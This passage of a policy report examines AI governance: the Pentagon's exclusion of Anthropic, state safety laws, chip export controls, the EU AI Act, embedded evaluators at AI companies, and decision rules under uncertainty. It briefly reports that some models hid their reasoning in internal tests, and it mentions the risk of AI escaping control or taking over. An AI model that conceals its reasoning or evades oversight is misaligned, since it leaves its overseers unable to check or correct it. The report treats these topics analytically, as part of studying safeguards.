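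Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 act, in light of its legislative history, as aimed at "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Because she thought the act did not authorise the exclusion, she did not decide the free speech question.

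The two laws are worded differently, so both courts could be right about what each law permits. They disagree more directly about why the government acted. Katsas's timeline shows that Anthropic's general advocacy did not provoke the government, but Anthropic's final refusal was both a contract decision and a public criticism, so the timing cannot settle which one the government was reacting to.

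The scale of the response is better evidence. A department worried about reliability could have stopped using Claude and kept it out of its contractors' military products without forbidding those contractors to deal with Anthropic in unrelated business. But the surviving designation covers only the department's own supply chain, which fits the reliability argument much better than Hegseth's original order did.

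### What has happened since

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier supports the request in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

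The exclusion has been in force since March. In April the appeals court refused to suspend it during an active military conflict, weighing the military's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Also in April, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how the government might use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

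### Borrowed powers

This was abuse if Lin and Henderson are right. But if Katsas is right, Congress granted a power so broad that the government can lawfully use it against a stubborn supplier, and the fault is in how the law was written. Hegseth's order to contractors is a simpler case, because he claimed a power he did not have.

The government used powers from procurement and security law to threaten Anthropic. It did not need an AI safety law to do so, and blocking such laws would not have protected the company. President Joe Biden had also relied on an existing law when he issued an order in October 2023 that used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the same act to force a developer to remove its restrictions.

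People who fear strong governance can reasonably ask what Hegseth would have done with a licensing system. The designation threatened part of Anthropic's revenue, but losing a licence could have stopped it from selling its best models to anyone. People who want more governance can answer that Congress had left the rules on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance so open that a supplier's contract became the main obstacle to those uses. If a statute had banned them, they would not have been "lawful uses", and the department would have had no reason to punish a supplier for refusing them.

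### State laws and a voluntary accord

The American measures that do aim at AI safety give officials much less power.

| Measure | Power it grants | Possible misuse | Known effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Suing disfavoured companies over vague wording | Companies have published safety frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation | Selective enforcement, as in California | None yet; it takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
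| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers must have annual independent audits | Auditors could go easy on clients or leak secrets | None yet; audits start in 2028 |
| White House accord | None in law | Officials could put informal pressure on companies | Too early to tell; the first deadline is December 31, 2026 |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and must not punish whistleblowers. The state cannot block a model, and the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company these duties cover. A hostile attorney general would therefore have much less leverage than Hegseth had, but the small penalty also may not deter a company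 that expects to gain billions from a release.

Companies also write the plans that the state holds them to. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI denied this and said the plan's wording was ambiguous. If companies can benefit from ambiguity in their own plans, they have a reason to write them vaguely.

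New York's law is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois was the first state to require outside audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in July in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An audit could reveal that a company is ignoring its own plan, but an auditor who depends on the company's fees may not want to report it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, and Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts in accounts that Andersen had approved.

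The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.) Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

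A voluntary accord gives officials no new powers, but companies may still feel pressured to join because of the powers officials already have. The government announced the accord four days after it won the right to keep Anthropic out of military supply chains, and any company that sells to the government would have noticed. Informal pressure is also harder to challenge than a law, since it may leave no written decision for a judge to review. Companies can misuse an accord too, by citing it as a reason not to pass binding rules.

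### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow China's development of military AI.

The first US controls on chip exports covered only chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, a version with slower connections, for Chinese customers. The government restricted the H800 too a year later, but the Chinese company DeepSeek still trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much wider rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including Poland, a NATO ally. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply.

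The controls also displaced some of the activity they were meant to stop. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing any.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 tries to end that practice. Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To comply, exporters will need to know who uses those data centres and how much. A control on shipping chips has become a reason to monitor the customers of foreign businesses, much as a cap on training runs could lead regulators to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

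The rule may still achieve its purpose. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published in *The Business Times* in November, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. Moonshot has reasons to overstate the harm, and the rule is too new to test the prediction. In the longer term, the controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which could leave the United States with less leverage than it started with.

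The US government has also used export licences to raise money, a purpose unrelated to security. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licences. The payment did not reduce any danger from China having the chips, and without such a danger the companies should not have needed to pay. In 2018 Congress had banned fees for export licence applications. The deal looks more like abuse than anything in the state AI laws, although it attracted less attention than the Anthropic case.

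### The EU AI Act

The European Union gave its officials stronger powers than any US state did. They can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for a banned use of AI. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk.

An early law can easily miss the technology that turns out to matter most, as the first draft of the EU's AI Act did. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and sorted AI systems by their uses. General-purpose models have no single use, so legislators had to add separate rules for them late in the process.

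Most of the rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Legislators agreed to the delay in 2026. A major reason was that the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The delay spared companies from having to guess what the law required, but it left job applicants without the promised protection for more than another year.

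Evidence that the EU's AI Act drives AI out of Europe is weak. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, but its main complaint was about data protection law, which predates the AI Act.

### Industry influence

AI companies have tried hard to influence these rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how companies might capture it. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no rules, weak rules, or rules that overemphasise some goals.

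Interviews like these can identify possible routes of influence, but not how often influence changes a rule. Seventeen people's opinions are also far from enough evidence to meet Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that cut the maximum to $1 million and brought the law closer to California's. Industry pressure may explain the cut, but so might a sincere wish to give companies consistent rules.

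Campaign spending is easier to see. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes what its supporters call a patchwork of state AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

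*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the newsletter Transformer after the November elections, judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well. Campaign money can still influence legislators who want to avoid being targeted, and election results would not show that influence. Anthropic's spending deserves the same suspicion, since a company can profit from rules that burden its rivals. The state laws offer little evidence of this so far, because their main duties fall on the largest developers and spare small ones.

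### Which failures have appeared

The clearest evidence is of error and risk displacement, and it comes mostly from chip controls. Regulators set thresholds that a manufacturer could design around, and demand moved to smugglers and overseas data centres. The evidence of abuse is serious but contested. It consists mainly of one court's finding that the government retaliated using powers that predate modern AI, and a payment for export licences that is difficult to justify on security grounds. Nobody has shown that state officials have abused the new safety laws, though two of the three have not taken effect.

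Companies have clearly sought influence, but no one has shown that they have captured a regulator. So far, AI rules have tended to end early or be delayed, so the worry that they will stay in place too long remains only a fear. Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months, his wider chip rule ended before companies had to obey it, and the EU postponed much of its act.

This record is too short to be reassuring. The chip controls are four years old and SB 53 is eleven months old, whereas the studies of emergency powers covered decades. Auditors also found no significant problems with Section 702 for several years after Congress passed it.

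## Which safeguards make a power harder to abuse, and do they work?

A power's clean early record proves little, so much depends on the limits lawmakers attach to it at the start. Each limit has a drawback, usually slower action or missed dangers.

### Narrow triggers and purpose limits

A trigger defines when officials may use a power, and a purpose limit defines what they may use it for. Both guard against abuse because judges and journalists can compare them with what officials did. A few words can determine how far a power reaches. The split rulings on Anthropic, for example, depended partly on whether a statute referred to "an adversary" or "any person".

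After the emergency of 1975–77, India narrowed the grounds for declaring one. Indira Gandhi had cited "internal disturbance", which could describe almost any large protest. In 1978 Parliament changed the phrase to "armed rebellion" and required a two-thirds vote in each house to approve an emergency and to renew it every six months. No Indian government has declared a national emergency since. But these limits don't constrain a government that rules by decree without declaring an emergency, as the Israel Democracy Institute says Narendra Modi's has done.

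A narrow trigger can also miss a danger its drafters did not foresee, as a fixed compute threshold would if training became more efficient.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause is meant to keep a power from lasting by default, because the power expires unless legislators vote to renew it. In security law this often fails. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) cites an international study by John Finn, which found that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire. Sixteen sections of the USA PATRIOT Act were due to lapse at the end of 2005. Congress renewed them after little evaluation and made 14 permanent.

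Temporary laws in general do better. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament expired. Yet Israel has been in a declared state of emergency since its creation, even though each declaration can last at most a year. This is probably because politicians fear being blamed for the next attack if they end the emergency, but are unlikely to be blamed for letting a pilot scheme lapse.

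Even security powers sometimes end. In 2007 Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending police powers of preventive arrest and compelled testimony, and they lapsed until Parliament restored them in 2013. In 2003 Australia gave its domestic intelligence agency a temporary power to detain people for questioning. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that the next expiry date and official review would make little difference, because politics would decide the outcome. Australia's Parliament kept renewing the power, but in 2020 it repealed the detention part, as an official reviewer had recommended. The agency had never used that part. The same law widened the agency's power to question people.

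Molloy and colleagues argue that a sunset clause works only if it is clearly drafted and leads to a serious review. Forcese writes in *Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-Terrorism Law* that two Canadian parliamentary committees reviewed the country's 2001 anti-terrorism law, but their reports came years late. The Commons committee's membership had also changed since it heard most of the evidence.

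Expiry dates can end a useful power because of an unrelated quarrel, as nearly happened with Section 702. They can also help a government get more power, since legislators will accept a harsh measure more readily if they think it is temporary. If they then renew it out of habit, the public may be worse off than if the bill had never had an expiry date.

### Rising majorities

Ackerman (2004), a law professor at Yale, proposed making each renewal of emergency powers harder than the last. After a terrorist attack, the executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Continuing it would take 60% for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% for each two-month extension from then on. After about seven months, just over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency by voting against renewal.

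Votes on the PATRIOT Act suggest that supermajority thresholds could matter. The House of Representatives passed the original act by 357 to 66, or 84%, which would have cleared the highest threshold. In December 2005 it approved the renewal by 251 to 174, or 59%, which would have failed the lowest.

A government that needs opposition votes has more reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and give those committees immediate access to all documents.

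No country has adopted the full scheme. South Africa comes close, because its constitution requires a 60% vote for every extension of a state of emergency after the first. During the pandemic, however, its government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, and a minister renewed it monthly for two years without a parliamentary vote. Supermajorities also do little where one party dominates. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament gave Viktor Orbán's government the power to rule by decree with no end date. The vote was 137 to 53, or 72% in favor, which is enough for Ackerman's third vote but not his fourth.

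*Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule, 2011) rejects Ackerman's approach. One reason to doubt it is that a legislature frightened enough to need the rule might also repeal it, unless it was part of the constitution. Ackerman concedes that an elaborate emergency procedure could tempt officials to declare more emergencies. The scheme is also better suited to temporary dangers. If controls on AI needed 80% support every two months, they would almost certainly end even if the danger remained.

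### Court review and the duty to give reasons

Courts can correct both abuse and error, but they are least reliable when people are most afraid. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, part of a policy that put about 120,000 people in camps. Justice Hugo Black, who wrote the decision, was one of the court's great defenders of civil liberties, and Ackerman takes his ruling as a sign of how dangerous the emergency seemed at the time. Congress approved compensation in 1988, but the court did not repudiate the decision until 2018.

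India's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that people detained under Indira Gandhi's emergency could not ask a judge to free them. The government later passed over the only dissenting judge for chief justice. Britain's highest court did better in 2004, when it ruled that detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial violated their human rights. But the court could not strike down the law, and the detentions ended because Parliament chose to replace them with milder restrictions.

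Judges also know less than the agencies they review. American courts partly make up for this by requiring agencies to give reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court blocked the repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not properly justified the repeal. In 2019 it blocked a census question about citizenship, because the government's stated reason appeared to be a pretext. The duty to give reasons can therefore protect useful regulation as well as restrain officials.

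Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, applies these lessons to the use of AI in governing AI. Governments and companies will probably use AI this way, and the people in charge may not understand its decisions. Caputo suggests delegating only specific tasks, with a clear guiding principle, and keeping people closely involved in decisions such as setting critical risk thresholds. For example, an AI could research and propose a rule on when companies must test their models, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. The AI would have to give its reasons and respond to public comments.

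An AI system can write a plausible reason for almost any decision. Caputo hopes that researchers can check these reasons by studying a model's internal workings and monitoring its reasoning, which might give people more insight into AI systems than they have into human agencies. But Mills reported for Axios that some models had hidden their reasoning in internal tests.

Careful procedure is also slow. US workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and an AI rule delayed that long would be obsolete before it took effect.

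### Authority split between several bodies

Requiring several bodies to agree makes it harder for one corrupt or mistaken official to misuse a power, but it also blocks more justified uses. Suppose each of three bodies would approve 90% of justified requests and 30% of abusive ones. If they judge independently and all must agree, they will approve about 73% of the justified requests and under 3% of the abusive ones. If one president appoints all three, they may make the same mistakes, and abusive requests could then succeed nearly 30% of the time.

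The Roman Republic split authority in this way for about three centuries. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, to appoint a dictator for up to six months. A consul could not appoint himself, and the Senate kept control of the money. Ackerman reports that Rome appointed about ninety dictators and that none stayed past the limit. But the rules did not stop generals with loyal armies. Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

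### A proposal that lists its own dangers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) combines many of these safeguards in a scheme modelled on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. AI companies would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches in their internal models to a government clearinghouse, which would alert specialist teams. Controls would tighten as risk built up across the industry and relax when progress slowed.

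Formulas would guide the controls, leaving officials less to decide. One score multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and reach, each rated from 0 to 1. A model with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 would score a tenth of its compute. Higher scores would mean more testing, more outside audits and tighter isolation. Officials could still abuse their discretion when choosing the factors, and companies could game the factors, so Mehta proposes standard tables and independent checks.

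Unusually for an AI proposal, the paper treats the regulator as a possible threat. Officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, force companies to help intelligence agencies or build in backdoors, or punish companies that fall out of favour. A hostile government could also inherit a voluntary reporting system unchanged. Mehta's remedies include penalties for using the data for other purposes, an oversight board with seats for companies and civil society, court review and sunset clauses. The clearinghouse would not collect model weights or user data.

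Mehta acknowledges that these measures reduce the risk but do not remove it. The proposed American version also splits authority less than it seems to. The Bureau of Industry and Security would receive the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate them, but both belong to the Commerce Department and answer to the same secretary.

### Disclosure, liability and insurance

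A duty to publish can expose secret projects with little delay or added power, but it may not change behaviour. After Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, a well-known study linked the grades to a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. In 2019 Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined the data and attributed the fall to the end of a salmonella outbreak. Disclosure works best when readers can act on what they learn, but most people cannot tell whether an AI company's safety plan is any good.

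Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so it has a reason to be careful even if no regulator has thought of the danger. No official has to approve anything in advance. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, so it has little financial reason to spend more than $1 billion on prevention. Liability also cannot work after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

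The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. He would also require companies to insure against the harm they might do. An insurer has money at stake, so it may inspect its customers and charge the careless ones more. But being insured may also make companies less careful. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied traffic deaths in US states from 1970 to 1998 and found that laws reducing drivers' liability raised deaths by about 6%, and that wider insurance coverage raised deaths too.

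Insurers also have no data on unprecedented disasters, and compulsory insurance would give them something like the power to license. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but the law caps their liability for an accident at about $16 billion, roughly a tenth of what Fukushima cost.

### Checking chips without reading them

Technical methods could limit what inspectors learn when they enforce a cap on AI training. In a 2023 design by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training, a short code that changes if the model changes but reveals nothing about it. The developer would keep its own training records. Inspectors would compare those records with the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and rerun small parts of the training to confirm the match.

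Such a sample can be small. If 1% of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run, and the check never failed, inspectors who tested 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Testing a small sample protects against abuse because the inspectors never need to see the company's work as a whole. Rerunning part of the training, however, requires access to the model and data, so it would have to happen in a secure facility that both sides trust.

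Nobody has used the method on a large scale. It would miss chips that inspectors did not know existed, and security researchers have repeatedly broken chip features that were supposed to protect secrets. If the chips' design also let officials use the inspection system to switch them off remotely, officials could punish a company without going to court.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evidence of danger is too sensitive to publish, so outside evaluators can examine it on the public's behalf. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has done this at Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that a company risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because the report relied on a weak survey. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,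 Hua and Barnes, 2026) but did not use it.

Those terms improved in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and publish its assessments. Anthropic can no longer veto a report. It can require redactions, but METR can say that Anthropic required them and whether the missing evidence mattered.

METR soon used these rights. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public therefore could not check much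 of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will tell the public which requests OpenAI refused. But it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the ones outsiders know least about. Those findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

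NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

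Apollo Research planned four months of work across training, testing and internal use, and secured the right to explain the work's limits publicly (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). By early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The right to speak made the dispute public but did not give Apollo more access.

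A test is worth more when the testers have more access. For example, under Mehta's scheme, 1,000 hours of independent testing would count as 1,000 if the testers could examine the whole model, but as 200 if they could only send it questions. Even full access has limits. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control, so evaluators often have no clear standard to audit against.

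### AI that refuses unlawful orders

None of these measures would replace the protection that comes from soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd. In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars proposed "law-following AI", AI agents that refuse to break the law even when users tell them to. The scholars are especially concerned about AI that works for governments. If every military and police AI system refused illegal orders, a leader planning a coup would again need many human accomplices.

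Someone would still have to decide what is lawful. An AI that deferred to the government's own lawyers would be a weak check. In 2002, for example, US Justice Department lawyers advised that waterboarding prisoners was lawful. If the developer decided, a private company would have a veto over the state, which the Pentagon objected to in its dispute with Anthropic. Courts have the best claim to decide, but they cannot rule in the middle of a battle. They could settle common questions in advance, and the AI could consult a duty judge when there was time.

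Armies already use a simpler rule for emergencies. In 1956 Israeli border police killed nearly fifty Arab villagers who were returning home unaware of a new curfew. The court that tried the officers held that soldiers must refuse an order so plainly illegal that a black flag flies over it. An AI could follow the same standard, obeying in doubtful cases and refusing only in obvious ones. That would rule out massacres but do less against a leader who gained power through a series of legally debatable steps.

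AI also makes errors of judgement more dangerous, because thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake, either refusing a lawful order or obeying an illegal one, whereas thousands of soldiers will interpret an order in different ways. A government that controls the model could also retrain it, so an outside body would need to test the version in use and approve changes. No government has set up such a system.

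### When the government is the abuser

A safeguard is most useful against a government if it keeps working when officials ignore it, but many safeguards depend on officials' cooperation. Purpose limits and court orders work only if officials obey them, and a sunset clause works only if officials stop when the law expires. Even then, other approvals can keep a programme going, as with Section 702. Law-following AI also depends on officials' cooperation if the executive can retrain it. Liability and insurance mainly restrain companies rather than governments.

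Internal watchdogs are also vulnerable. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Dividing authority is a stronger safeguard when the person abusing it cannot dismiss the others who share it. In January 2021 Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there. Raffensperger refused, and Trump could not dismiss him because he was elected by Georgia's voters. Rules that require increasingly large majorities offer similar protection as long as the opposition holds enough seats. A government also does not control the foreign inspectors who check its compliance with a treaty, although it can expel them.

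Data that a government never collected is even harder to abuse. If a government keeps an archive of companies' computing records, a future official can ignore the rule against misusing it. Chip checks that record only whether a company complied would therefore be safer than detailed logs under strict rules, though they would give honest investigators less information.

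## How should one choose when the probabilities are unknown?

Safeguards can make a power less dangerous, but nobody knows exactly how dangerous the power remains or how much disaster it would prevent. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they know what could happen but not how likely it is. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) adds a middle case, bounded uncertainty, where people know only that a probability lies in some range, such as 1% to 10%.

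The best way to choose depends partly on how much one knows. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* distinguishes cases where people have numerical probabilities, cases where they can only rank outcomes by likelihood, and cases where they cannot do even that. Four rules for choosing differ in how much knowledge they require. They are easiest to compare when applied to a single question, such as whether governments should agree on a worldwide cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model.

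### Expected loss with ranges

The expected loss from an outcome is the harm it would do multiplied by its probability. The rule is to add up these losses for each option and choose the one with the smallest total. The earlier model of the best strength of governance, *g*, used single numbers for this, but it is more honest to use ranges when nobody knows the numbers.

Sunstein recommends break-even analysis, which means checking whether a measure is worthwhile across the whole range of possible outcomes. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it without waiting for a more precise estimate.

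The compute cap is a harder case. Suppose that extinction and permanent tyranny are equally bad, and that the cap would remove between 1 and 10 percentage points of extinction risk while adding between 0.5 and 4 points of tyranny risk. (These numbers are invented.) At best the cap lowers the total risk by 9.5 points and at worst raises it by 3, so the ranges alone don't settle whether to adopt it. But a safeguard that kept the added tyranny risk below 1 point would make the cap worthwhile across the whole range.

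Sunstein calls it arbitrary to treat every number in a range as equally likely, because not knowing the probabilities is no reason to think they are equal. Under that assumption, one would use the midpoints, which favour the cap by 5.5 points to 2.25. The economist Milton Friedman thought the problem was unreal, since people's choices show what probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, yet the dogs can still face real uncertainty. But Friedman was right that any choice implies a judgement about the probabilities. An official who rejects the cap is acting as if its benefits are small or its dangers large, and writing down a range at least lets other people criticise that judgement.

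Comparing expected losses can also give a clear answer when a measure has few dangers of its own. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth after an AI takeover. It concludes that even a low risk is worth paying to reduce, and that the world spends far too little on AI safety research. This is a much better argument for funding research, which gives officials little power over anyone, than for a worldwide cap.

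### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a formal version of "better safe than sorry". In its weak form, which governments endorsed at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In its strong form, anyone who wants to do something risky must first prove that it is safe.

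Sunstein accepts the weak form as common sense, but argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) that the strong form "leads in no direction at all". For example, ground-level ozone damages people's health, but some evidence suggests it also protects them from skin cancer and cataracts. A regulator who had to prevent every possible harm would have to both restrict ozone strictly and leave it alone.

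The compute cap creates the same deadlock. AI companies cannot prove that more powerful models will be safe, so the strong principle requires a cap. Supporters of the cap cannot prove that a world authority would never become a tyranny, so the principle also forbids such an authority. Limiting the principle to catastrophes would resolve the ozone case but not this one, because both dangers here are catastrophes.

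Sunstein argues that people believe the precautionary principle guides them because they look at only some of the risks, usually the ones that come to mind most easily. Someone who reads about rogue AI and someone whose parents fled a police state could apply it with equal sincerity and reach opposite conclusions. Commercial interests also choose their principles. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) reports that interest groups in the AI debate advocate both principles.

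The weak form of the precautionary principle is more useful because it lets governments match the response to the evidence. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. On that scale, governments should require companies to report their models' capabilities long before capping computing power. But the evidence needed to justify controls may arrive too late to act on.

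### The least bad worst case

Another rule, called maximin, is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst case is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, offers an example. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds, B is the sensible choice.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, uses this reasoning to argue for meaningful regulation of AI now. He points to a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of human extinction, or something equivalent, at 10% or more. Their estimates are rough, but he thinks it would be reckless to wait for precise ones.

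Gardiner took three conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about the gains they give up, and the outcome they are avoiding is unacceptable. Sunstein doubts that AI meets the second condition, since eliminating its worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary improvements in health and wealth. He adds that a society facing many possible catastrophes could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for dangers that are less terrible but almost certain. He finds maximin most attractive when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it means giving up little.

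Tokson's argument works if extinction is the only catastrophe considered. If permanent tyranny is also possible, maximin can't decide between having a cap and not having one. Without a cap, AI could cause extinction, and a government or company could use it to seize permanent power, the danger behind the 23% forecast of extreme power concentration. With a cap, a secret project could still cause extinction, and the authority enforcing the cap could become the tyranny. Both options therefore have the same worst case, whether that is extinction or tyranny.

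If we assume that the cap works perfectly, the rule gives a clear but absurd answer. The cap might, for example, cut the chance of extinction from 50% to zero but create a one-in-a-million chance of tyranny, which was otherwise impossible. Anyone following the rule who thought tyranny even slightly worse than extinction would have to reject the cap.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka faced a similar problem during the Cold War. Keeping nuclear weapons risked a nuclear war, while giving them up risked Soviet domination, which he considered less terrible but more likely. For people who can rank the harms and probabilities but not measure them, he proposed choosing whatever gives the lowest chance of any disaster, which he concluded favoured keeping the weapons. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, replied that the necessary ranking was incomplete, because war was still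 possible after disarmament and domination was still possible if the weapons were kept. Kavka therefore needed to compare the total chance of disaster under each policy. Applied to AI, his rule would require knowing whether the combined chance of extinction or tyranny is lower with a cap than without one, and it would give no extra weight to the worse of the two.

### Keeping options open

If people expect to know more later, they can choose reversible steps that will teach them something. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value".

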